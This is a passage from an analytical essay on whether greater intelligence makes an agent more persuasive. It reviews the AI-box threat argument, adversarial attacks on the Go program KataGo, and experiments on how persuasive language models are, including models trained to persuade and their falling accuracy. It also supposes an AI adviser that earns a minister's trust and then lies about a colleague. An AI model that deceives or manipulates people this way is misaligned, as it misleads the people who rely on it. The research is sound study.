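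Many of the people who replied to Armstrong said they would switch the machine off, but they gave different reasons. Some doubted that an AI could learn enough about Dave through a text terminal to copy him. Others argued that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, or that a copy has no power to release anyone. Several preferred a fixed policy of destroying any AI that makes threats, since an AI able to predict this would not make one. Armstrong's post shows that a human can write a short argument that is hard to refute, but it doesn't show that the argument would get anyone to open the box.

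### Arguments for giving to charity

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments that tested short arguments on ordinary readers with real money at stake. Participants read stories about a child whom donations had helped, philosophical arguments for giving, or both. In this line of research, the stories raised donations, but the arguments the researchers wrote themselves repeatedly failed to.

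The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wondered whether he and his colleagues were bad at writing persuasive arguments. In 2019 he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman announced a contest for an argument of at most 500 words, with a $1,000 prize, half of it for a charity of the author's choice. They asked for fairly dry philosophy, without stories, particular individuals or vivid emotional content. They chose 20 of about 100 entries, tested them on about 2,500 people online, and took the best five to a second round.

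In that round, about 335 people read each argument and 471 read part of a middle-school physics text. All of them then learned that one in ten would receive an extra $10, and decided in advance how much of it to give to one of six charities. Schwitzgebel reported that those who read the physics text gave $2.58 on average, and those who read the winning argument gave $3.98, 54% more.

Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning text, which is 176 words long. They explain that trachoma, an eye infection, slowly blinds children in poor countries, and that $25 can prevent one case of blindness. They then ask readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. They argue that someone who would pay $25,000 values their child's sight a thousand times as much as $25, and so should give the $25 if a distant child's suffering matters more than a thousandth as much as their own child's.

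The other finalists raised between $3.32 and $3.86, and the experiment was too small to rank the five. They took quite different approaches. One compared keeping the money to pushing a button that pays $10 and exposes four children to malaria, and another cited the agreement of religions and ethicists. Arguments this effective can't be especially rare if a single contest produced five, although Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had failed several times to write one.

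The contest provides less evidence about why the texts worked. Since the comparison group read about physics, the higher donations might have come from the reasoning, from the facts about cheap treatment, or just from thinking about sick children. A group that read the facts without the argument would have helped separate these explanations.

The team later tested 90 of the entries on nearly 9,000 people. In *What types of argument convince people* (2024), a preliminary analysis, Schwitzgebel reported that arguments that mentioned children raised $3.76 on average, against $3.26 for the rest. Arguments that answered specific objections did slightly worse than those that did not. But the team had not varied these features independently, so an argument that mentioned children often had other advantages too. According to *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, the later paper on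 both experiments, arguments worked better when they mentioned children, the specific impact of a donation, or large benefits at low cost. (AI persuaders seem to depend more on the sheer number of factual claims they make, as the next section explains.)

At least the main factual claim in the winning text holds up. When Schwitzgebel asked about the $25, Singer and Lindauer pointed to a study that put the cost of treatment at $7.14 in 2004, with a 77% cure rate. That is about $9 per cure, so $25 was a conservative estimate. The effect was modest, however, since the average reader of the winning argument still kept about $6 of a $10 windfall.

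### An empty reason at the photocopier

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested even shorter arguments in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard no reason. Some heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. Others heard that the experimenter had to make copies, which is true of almost anyone who wants to use a photocopier. The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

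| Reason given | Agreed to a small request | Agreed to a large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For small requests, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for large requests only the real one helped. People apparently paid attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them more. Popular accounts often leave out the result for large requests and conclude that the word "because" is persuasive on its own.

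The small-request groups also had only 15 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% is the difference between 9 people and 14, which could fairly easily be chance. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness?* (1985), Valerie Folkes found that the quality of the reason mattered even for small requests. People were less willing to help when the reason was something the person asking could control, such as not wanting to wait.

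Letting someone with a few pages go first does little harm, so it may not be worth the time to examine their reason. Langer's results are therefore poor evidence that a few empty words could get people to do something that matters to them.

### Beating a stronger player at Go

A much weaker agent can defeat a stronger one if it finds the right weakness. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, which the program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacking program.

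The attacker won by exploiting a blind spot. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo kept predicting an almost certain win until it was too late to save the stones, even though a human player could have seen the danger. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

After the attacking program found the trick, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The strategy can be stated briefly and is fairly easy to follow, but it had not become common knowledge despite years of play against KataGo.

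Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and trained new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had trained one version on positions from the original attack, and it lost 91% of its games to a new attacker. A version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining lost 81%, and a program with a different kind of neural network lost 78%. The defences gave some protection against attacks the researchers already knew about, but none was secure against new ones.

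This is only an analogy for persuasion. KataGo has to make a move every turn, whereas a listener can refuse to continue, take a week to think or ask a friend. The attacker could also practise against an exact copy of its opponent, which no persuader can do with a human listener, though a persuader might well have a copy of an AI listener. And the attacker doesn't offer KataGo any reasons. Its moves lead KataGo to misjudge the position very confidently, which is the closest the attack comes to persuasion. The attack shows that great general ability can coexist with a blind spot that a much weaker opponent can exploit, but it doesn't show that people have similar blind spots for arguments.

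### Content and weakness

We can test whether a short argument works through its content or through a weakness in the listener by asking whether it would still persuade someone who understood exactly why it worked. Frege understood Russell's letter completely and still had to give up his axioms. A reader who has checked the cost of treating trachoma and thought about the comparison with their own child may still see good reason to give, so the winning text can work through its content, even if pity accounts for some of the donations. The empty reason at the photocopier would probably lose its effect on anyone who noticed that it was empty, just as a Go player who sees the ring closing can save the stones. Armstrong's threat is harder to place, because philosophers still disagree about whether the reasoning behind it is sound. But the argument favours whichever side promises more copies, so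 it is a poor guide to whether an AI is safe to release.

An argument that works through its content may take great intelligence to find, but anyone can then repeat it, and a more intelligent listener is often more likely to accept it. A persuader who exploits a listener's weakness mainly needs to know the listener or have many chances to practise. The listener's general intelligence may then be little protection, as KataGo's overall skill at Go was.

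## Whether more intelligent persuaders persuade more

The first premise of the common argument is that a more intelligent agent finds more persuasive arguments. For a long time nobody could test this properly, because researchers cannot vary a human persuader's intelligence and measure the effect on listeners. They can now come close to that test by giving language models of very different ability the same conclusion to argue for and measuring how much each one changes people's minds.

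### What people expected

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. Others expected superhuman persuasion to come late. People have always depended on persuading one another, so evolution may have made them very good at it, whereas it never selected for skill at higher mathematics. Training AI to persuade also looked harder than training it to program, because a computer can check whether a program runs but can't easily check whether a reply has changed somebody's mind.

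The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubted that intelligence gives this kind of power. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, he considered how to get an unwilling cat into its carrier. He argued that Stephen Hawking, though far more intelligent than any cat, would have struggled because he could not predict a cat's behaviour very well and was too weak to pick one up. Albert Einstein could have done it, but mostly through physical strength.

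*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked), replies that one can train a cat with rewards, given time, and that anyone with an internet connection can hire a person to pick it up. More importantly, it argues, people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, which makes them much easier than cats to move with words alone. This seems right. A cat can't understand an argument, so its stubbornness tells us little about listeners who can. The example does show that even a huge capability gap doesn't help a persuader who has no way to use it.

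Another argument starts from people who are already unusually persuasive. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can win over listeners nobody else can, though none of them succeeds with everyone. Suppose three such persuaders each move a different 20% of an audience. Someone who had mastered all three approaches, and could tell which to use on whom, would move 60% using only methods humans have already used. But one persuader may not be able to master all three. A cult leader's hold on his followers may depend on isolating them from their families, for example, and a persuader who has only words can't copy that.

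In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher McKenna argues that the reach of persuasive AI and who controls it are more worrying than any increase in its persuasive power. He thinks people are fairly vigilant, so there may be limits to how far anyone can persuade them. But whoever owns a persuasive AI can use it on millions of people at once, and a few companies could dominate the arguments the public hears. A campaign that moves each listener by 8 points and reaches a million people has a far larger total effect than one that moves each listener by 13 points and reaches 10,000. McKenna wrote when the evidence suggested that AI was roughly as persuasive as people, which has since changed, at least for conversations in text.

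### Larger models and single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on 10 American political issues. Of the 25,982 Americans they recruited, some read a model's message, some read one by a human researcher, and some read nothing. All of them then rated how much they agreed with the position being argued.

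A model of average size for the sample, with about 38 billion parameters, moved its readers 5.8 percentage points (pp). If *N* is the number of parameters in billions, the fitted effect is roughly

5.8 + 1.26 × ln(*N*/38),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 pp, and making it ten times larger adds about 2.9 pp. Going from 38 to 76 billion parameters therefore gains as much as going from 380 to 760 billion, which is a much more expensive step.

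Even this gain may only reflect that larger models stay on task more reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the models on whether their messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed at this, and large ones hardly ever did. Once the researchers allowed for these failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness to a statistically significant degree. Neither did message length, readability, or use of moral or emotional language. The best models already had perfect scores for staying on task, and none of the 24 was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

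The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and 24 models is a small sample. Still, the result fits the idea that a persuader needs enough ability to write a competent message but gains little from having more. A 200-word political message may leave little room for greater ability to make a difference.

### Size and training in conversation

A persuader can do more in a conversation because they can answer the listener's objections as they come up. In three later experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model did.

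The researchers measured size by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.6 pp more persuasion. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the figure was 1.8 pp. Among models that commercial developers had trained by their own methods, it was only 0.3 pp, and the true figure could plausibly be from −1.2 to 1.9 pp.

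Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much the later stages of training can matter. Outside estimates suggest they used the same amount of compute, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The fitted trend predicts a smaller gain even from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than xAI's Grok 3, which used about 12 times as much compute.

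These results count against a close link between a model's size and its persuasiveness, but size is only a rough measure of intelligence. Later training can improve a model's reasoning as well as its persuasiveness, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the listener's view had moved, they trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the effect of a reply. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor picked the one it rated most persuasive. This resembles the private rehearsal available to the persuader in the raffle, and it partly answers the doubt about whether anyone could train a model to persuade. With the predictor's help, a small model of 8 billion parameters moved people about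 9 percentage points instead of about 6, which matched the older GPT-4o.

The small model matched the large one only with a larger model's help, since the predictor that chose among its drafts was a version of GPT-4o. Training models instead to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations barely changed their persuasiveness (0.3 pp). The predictor helped the commercial models much less, adding about 0.6 pp on average, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice between them to matter.

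### Knowing the listener

Premise 1 would be more plausible if general intelligence brought a good understanding of other people, but in humans the link is modest. Meta-analyses have found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and the ability to recognise emotions. At that correlation, someone who scores higher than 84% of people on an intelligence test would on average recognise emotions better than about 58% of people. A brilliant person may therefore be a poor judge of what will move a listener. The same correlation may not hold for AI systems, which learn about people in a very different way.

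Information about the individual listener also helped AI persuaders less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party affiliation. This increased persuasion by 0.4 percentage points on average and never by more than 1 point. McKenna describes an earlier experiment with a more worrying result. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people in debates when it had no information about its opponents, but clearly more persuasive when it received basic facts about them. The later experiments were far larger, so their figure deserves more weight.

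The models' instructions made more difference. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that political psychologists recommend did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on drawing out the listener's experiences. These results give little support to the idea of a persuader who picks the perfect approach for each person, though a few minutes with a stranger may not be enough to learn which approach that is.

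### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with unusually persuasive people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They released the work in June 2026 and revised it after a follow-up survey in September.

In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or one of several AI models, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told the listeners which they were chatting with. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

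The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

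| Persuaders | Number of people | Effect on listeners (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten positions, and no individual human in the first two experiments outperformed it. The best human, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for AI. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

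The differences between the human persuaders also bear on premise 1. Elite debaters, who had training, time to prepare and the chance to win large prizes, moved listeners only 3.6 percentage points further than ordinary people, who had no time to prepare and could win a bonus of only £10. Within each group, persuaders typically differed by less than 1 percentage point. Nobody tested the persuaders' intelligence, but if high intelligence made a large difference in a short text conversation, a few of the debaters would probably have been much more persuasive than the rest.

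The more advanced AI models were not always more persuasive either. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic reported from the June version that his company's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the strongest persuaders. Opus 4.1 is older than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but ranked above it. These results make Altman's forecast look better, since few people would have called any of these systems superhuman at general intelligence. It is unclear whether a lead of about 5 percentage points over experts amounts to the "superhuman persuasion" he had in mind.

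In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

All of this took place in text, between strangers. Canvassers and debaters usually speak to their audiences, and a friendly voice or confident manner helps less in a chat window. The software also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while the other person was writing. A fundraiser who could do both might have come closer.

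### Length, speed and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by about 1 pp after the coaching, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 pp before the coaching and by 4.1 pp after it.

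Restricting the AI had a much larger effect. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 pp.

The researchers think the number of factual claims explains this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The same relationship held among the human groups alone.

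More claims might help because each adds a little, or because the number of them makes the case look strong. Or most claims may do nothing, and a longer list is just more likely to contain the one that matters to a particular listener. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of persuading a listener, 12 claims would persuade about 22% of listeners and 37 claims about 53%. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

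But the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters therefore seem to have persuaded more per claim than the AI, either because they chose more telling facts or because they did something else that counting facts doesn't measure.

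These results don't quite show that the AI won by typing fast and not by thinking well, because producing 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour also takes a great deal of knowledge about the subject. The limit on length restricted the AI's use of that knowledge as well as its speed. A better test would separate the two by letting debaters paste from a large file of prepared facts, or by letting the AI write at length while limiting how many facts it could use. The restricted AI was also working in a format it had not practised, and training for short replies might have improved its performance.

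Still, the limits left the AI's general reasoning ability intact, and under them it only matched the debaters. So speed and breadth of knowledge explain the AI's lead better than superior reasoning does, though people often count all three as intelligence.

### The cost in accuracy

A persuader who succeeds by making many claims has little reason to leave out the doubtful ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the share tended to fall as models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. A listener would hear about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

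The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only about 2.5 percentage points. More likely, a model that keeps adding facts runs out of good ones and starts making false claims.

False claims did little to reduce persuasion either. In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims did (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). Hackenburg and colleagues also asked listeners whether the other party had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were actually inaccurate (0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. In the terms used earlier,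 these listeners were judging very badly, since they responded to true and false claims in nearly the same way.

A debater can also sound persuasive without arguing well. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates among 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built from three models. When members of the public compared extracts, all nine AI systems ranked above every student. When the researchers ranked the same debaters by wins under formal rules, the AI systems did much worse and the students were competitive with them.

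In the formal ranking, a debater lost only by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and every other debate counted as a draw. A debater who never gave way couldn't lose, so the students may have done well by being stubborn. The result is good evidence that the public's impression and the formal outcome differ, but weaker evidence that the students reasoned better.

### How long the effects lasted

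Of the listeners, 2,782 rated their opinions again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the people in the donation experiment another £1, about four and a half months after the first, and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

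The lasting lead of 1.5 percentage points is small, but it helps rule out some doubts about the original results. Listeners who were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted would have had little reason to keep doing so ten months later. Psychologists have also found that opinions tend to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. If the AI had persuaded listeners only by overwhelming them with text, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect. Instead, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'.

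A single conversation with a very persuasive stranger therefore seems to have little effect on most people's views by the following year. This gives some support to McKenna's emphasis on scale, because a persuader may need repeated conversations to have a lasting effect. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Trust earned by being right

An AI could also change people's minds without finding better arguments than anyone else. A minister might use an AI adviser every day to summarise her reading and warn her about problems that her staff have missed. It is nearly always right, and when she overrules it about a contract, the contract goes badly wrong. If it then tells her that a trusted colleague is working against her, it doesn't need a brilliant argument to convince her, because it has already told her many surprising things that turned out to be true.

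An old rule of Laplace's puts a number on this kind of trust. If an adviser has been right *n* times out of *n*, and the listener began with no idea how reliable the adviser was, the probability that the next statement is right is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 98 correct statements, the rule gives a 99% chance that the next one will be correct. But the rule works only if the next statement is like the ones before it. An adviser who can choose when to lie may tell the truth 98 times and then lie about the thing that matters, and no one could predict the lie from the record.

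Intelligence helps the persuader here, though not in the way premise 1 describes. A more able adviser is right more often and about more subjects, so people have better reasons to rely on it. They may also feel forced to rely on it if rivals who trust their own AI advisers get more done.

The minister has seen a critical report from a think tank, a worried note from her chief of staff and four letters from constituents, and she may think she has checked the story. Suppose she first gave the accusation a probability of 1%, and each of the six documents is three times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the documents are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and raise the probability to about 88%. If they all go back to the same AI, they count for no more than one document, and the probability should be only about 3%. To tell which is the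 case, she would need to find out where the documents came from, not just read them more carefully, and she may be relying on the AI for that too.

One objection is that this is deference, not persuasion. Politicians have always depended on technical advisers, many of whom exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political leanings. Democracies have survived even though politicians sometimes trusted these advisers too much or too little. On this view, the danger would become serious only if decision-makers could no longer follow the issues at all, even with help from rival advisers. People who take the danger more seriously reply that a human adviser could reach only a few decision-makers, who still mostly decided for themselves whether to believe him, while the same AI might advise thousands and also choose what they read.

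The objection is fair as a point about words, since the adviser has hardly constructed an argument and the minister has no faulty step to find. But that makes the minister's position harder, because skill at refuting arguments would not protect her. We can also learn little about this danger from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, because the listeners had no history with the persuader and nothing to lose by ignoring it.

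Earned trust has limits. An adviser's good record would not convince anyone that 1 plus 1 is 3, and the minister can ask a colleague about an accusation against them. A second adviser could also help if it draws on different sources and has no reason to tell the same lie.

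## Whether more intelligent listeners resist better

According to the common argument, only an equal or greater mind is safe from a persuader. If so, more intelligent listeners should be harder for the same persuader to mislead. Researchers can test this by giving the same message to listeners of different intelligence and seeing who changes their mind, without having to compare anyone to the persuader.

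However, a listener has to understand an argument before its reasoning can have any effect. Even a cunning case for a bad investment won't persuade a toddler. So very low ability might also protect a listener, and people of middling ability might be the easiest to persuade.

### Taking in a message and yielding to it

The psychologist William McGuire built this idea into a simple model in the 1960s. A message changes someone's mind only if they take it in and then yield to it, so

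influence = (chance of taking the message in) × (chance of yielding to it once taken in).

McGuire expected intelligence to raise the chance that a listener understands an argument and lower the chance that the listener then accepts it. More intelligent people follow more of what they hear, but they also notice more flaws in it and can think of more replies.

Suppose a listener has ability *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the chance of taking the message in is *x* and the chance of yielding to it is 1 − *x*. The chance that the message persuades the listener is then *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at both ends of the scale and highest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 1/4.

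Now suppose the message has two steps and the listener follows each with probability *x*. The chance of taking in the whole message falls to *x*², and influence becomes *x*²(1 − *x*). Its slope is 2*x* − 3*x*², which is zero at *x* = 2/3, so the most persuadable listener is now more able than before. With *n* steps, the peak is at *n*/(*n* + 1). The table compares two listeners with abilities of 0.4 and 0.7.

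| Message | Influence on the less able listener (0.4) | Influence on the abler listener (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can follow it | 60% | 30% |
| One step | 24% | 21% |
| Two steps | 10% | 15% |
| Four steps | 2% | 7% |

The more able listener is half as likely as the less able one to fall for the easiest message, but several times as likely to fall for the hardest. The columns also show that each added step makes the message less effective with both listeners, so these results don't give a persuader a reason to complicate a message.

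A more complex message can be more persuasive if the complexity also hides its flaw. Suppose that finding the flaw takes two steps as well, so that the chance of yielding rises from 1 − *x* to 1 − *x*². The two-step message then persuades the abler listener 25% of the time, up from 21% for the one-step message, but it persuades the less able listener only 13% of the time, down from 24%. The two-step message does better when *x*(1 + *x*) is greater than 1, or when the listener's ability is above about 0.62, so a persuader who knew this would use simple lies on most people and more complex ones on experts.

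The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured ability on such a scale. The model is also hard to refute, because it is compatible with almost any pattern. For example, the model and the common argument both predict that among university students with abilities from 0.6 to 0.9, the abler students would be better at resisting a one-step message. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to vary the difficulty of the message and include listeners of very different ability.

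McGuire also assumed that more intelligent listeners yield less, which makes sense only for bad arguments. If an argument is sound, a listener who understands it should accept it, however intelligent they are. More intelligent listeners are then easier to persuade because they are more likely to understand the argument, as Frege did when he read Russell's letter. So a finding that more intelligent people are harder to persuade reflects well on them only if the arguments they rejected were bad.

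### The last word

Many disputed questions have no agreed answer, so it is often hard to say which arguments a listener should have rejected. Researchers can get around this by varying something that plainly shouldn't matter. Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman (2016), in *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation*, varied which side people read first.

Their 32 participants, nearly all first-year students at the University of Toronto, read four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and did the same for genetic engineering in food. Each student read the case in favour first on one topic and the case against first on the other. They rated each topic on nine scales before and after reading. The researchers measured verbal ability by combining a vocabulary test with a reading comprehension test.

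Students with lower verbal ability moved towards whichever side they had read last, while the order made no difference to those with higher ability. The quality of the arguments can't explain this, because each set came first and last equally often. Mozuraitis and colleagues had expected the result, reasoning that weaker readers would struggle to keep the first side in mind while reading the second, and so would judge the topic by what they had just read.

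In McGuire's terms, this is a failure to take in the whole message, and it benefits any persuader who can speak last. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since students could not turn back to an earlier page, whereas someone with both cases on paper can reread the first. But all the readers were university students, so the experiment compared good readers with better ones, and the difference could be larger in the general population.

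Earlier research had linked the effect of order to a personality trait called *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. In one mock trial, each side offered its own interpretation of an ambiguous videotaped confession. People who enjoyed thinking tended to favor the side that spoke first, and the others the side that spoke last. Perhaps keen thinkers form an opinion early and then put their effort into defending it. Mozuraitis and colleagues found no such pattern, but their sample of 32 people was too small to rule it out. If the earlier finding holds up, a persuader can take advantage of thoughtful people too, by speaking first.

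### Forewarned listeners

Listeners can also prepare. A gatekeeper in the AI-box game knows in advance that someone will try to change his mind and what they want him to do. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) combined the results of experiments on whether such warnings help.

In 17 experiments, everyone heard an appeal against their own opinion, but only some had received a warning. The warned listeners ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the persuader's position, so a typical warned listener was less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned ones. Nearly all of the experiments found a difference in the same direction.

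In seven experiments, warned listeners were still, on average, about 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position than people who had heard no appeal. However, the results varied so much that the true average difference could be zero.

In 20 experiments, researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the appeal, and found that people had already moved towards the persuader by 0.37 standard deviations. The shift was large when they expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected someone like themselves (−0.04). Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose the argument give way early so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift nearly vanished if the experimenters then announced that they had cancelled the appeal. So a persuader's reputation for expertise can sway listeners in advance, but the effect seems to be brief.

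Resistance depended heavily on whether listeners cared about the topic and had a chance to think. Six of the experiments that delivered the appeal after the warning compared topics that mattered a lot to listeners with topics that mattered less, and in five of them the warning produced more resistance when the topic mattered. In two experiments by Chen and colleagues, warnings had the largest effects, about 1.5 standard deviations, but gave no protection when listeners were distracted between the warning and the appeal. The groups had only 20 to 40 people each, but the results fit the idea that warned listeners protect themselves by using the time before the appeal to think up reasons for what they already believe.

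That kind of preparation works against good arguments as well as bad ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant sign that the effect of a warning depended on how strong the persuader's arguments were, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed a difference. If there is none, a listener who used to accept 70% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones might accept 55% and 25% after a warning. By the formula for correct verdicts given earlier, this listener would get 65 out of 100 right both before and after, so the warning would have made them harder to persuade but no more accurate.

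### Intelligence in the service of one's own side

If listeners resist persuasion by thinking up arguments in reply, intelligence should help, because more intelligent people should be able to produce more of them. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports experiments that show which arguments they produce.

In one of these, 99 college, graduate and law students gave a snap judgment on a disputed public question and then wrote down every point they could think of. Judges counted the arguments for the student's own side and for the other side, and the students took a short intelligence test. Test scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the number of own-side arguments. At that correlation, someone who scores higher than 84% of people on the test would on average produce more own-side arguments than about 64% of people. For other-side arguments, the correlation was −0.08, which is indistinguishable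 from zero.

The same pattern appeared among 20 high-school students whom the researchers interviewed individually (0.53 for their own side and −0.18 for the other). The finding is suggestive but not firmly established, because the pattern did not appear in another group of 36 high-school students, and Perkins says he has no ready explanation for the difference.

The students could have produced far more arguments against their own views than they did. At first, the 20 students in the interviews gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and fewer than one for the other. The interviewer then gave general prompts, such as asking for a set number of further arguments, but didn't help with the topic itself. The students came up with about five more arguments for the other side. In another group, just asking students to cover both sides raised the average number of arguments for the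 other side from 0.8 to 2.0.

Some kinds of training also helped. A course of 16 lessons that told students to look for reasons against their own position roughly doubled the number they found, from 1.2 to 2.3. Two groups of students with quite different intelligence scores improved by similar amounts. Two semesters of debating classes added an argument for the student's own side but none for the other, even though the teachers stressed both sides and debaters have to argue whichever side they are assigned. A year at a prestigious law school produced no significant improvement for either side.

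The 20 students in the interviews thought of many new counterarguments, but only 3 switched sides. The more intelligent students were less likely to change their views, and when their confidence changed, it tended to rise. This sample is also small, but the result counts against the hope that intelligent people would correct themselves if they were made to consider the other side.

When a listener hears an argument that contradicts their beliefs, any objection to it is an own-side argument, which intelligence seems to help people find. An objection to an argument that supports their beliefs is an other-side argument, and intelligence seems to help much less with finding those unless something prompts the search. An intelligent listener may therefore resist unwelcome conclusions well, whether true or false, but have little defense against welcome ones. A persuader who wants such a listener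 to believe a falsehood would do well to present it as further support for something the listener already thinks. Perkins's experiments did not test this directly, because his students were writing down their own thoughts and not answering a persuader.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a more hopeful account, the argumentative theory of reasoning. They hold that people are lazy about the arguments they produce but demanding about the ones they hear from others, so a person can be bad at constructing arguments and still good at judging them. On this view, one-sided reasoning does limited harm as long as people argue with each other, because somebody else will supply the objections. Perkins's results fit the first half of the theory, since his students stopped after a few convenient reasons although they could easily have found more. The students never had to judge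 anyone else's case, so the results don't test the second half.

### One-sided arguments and language models

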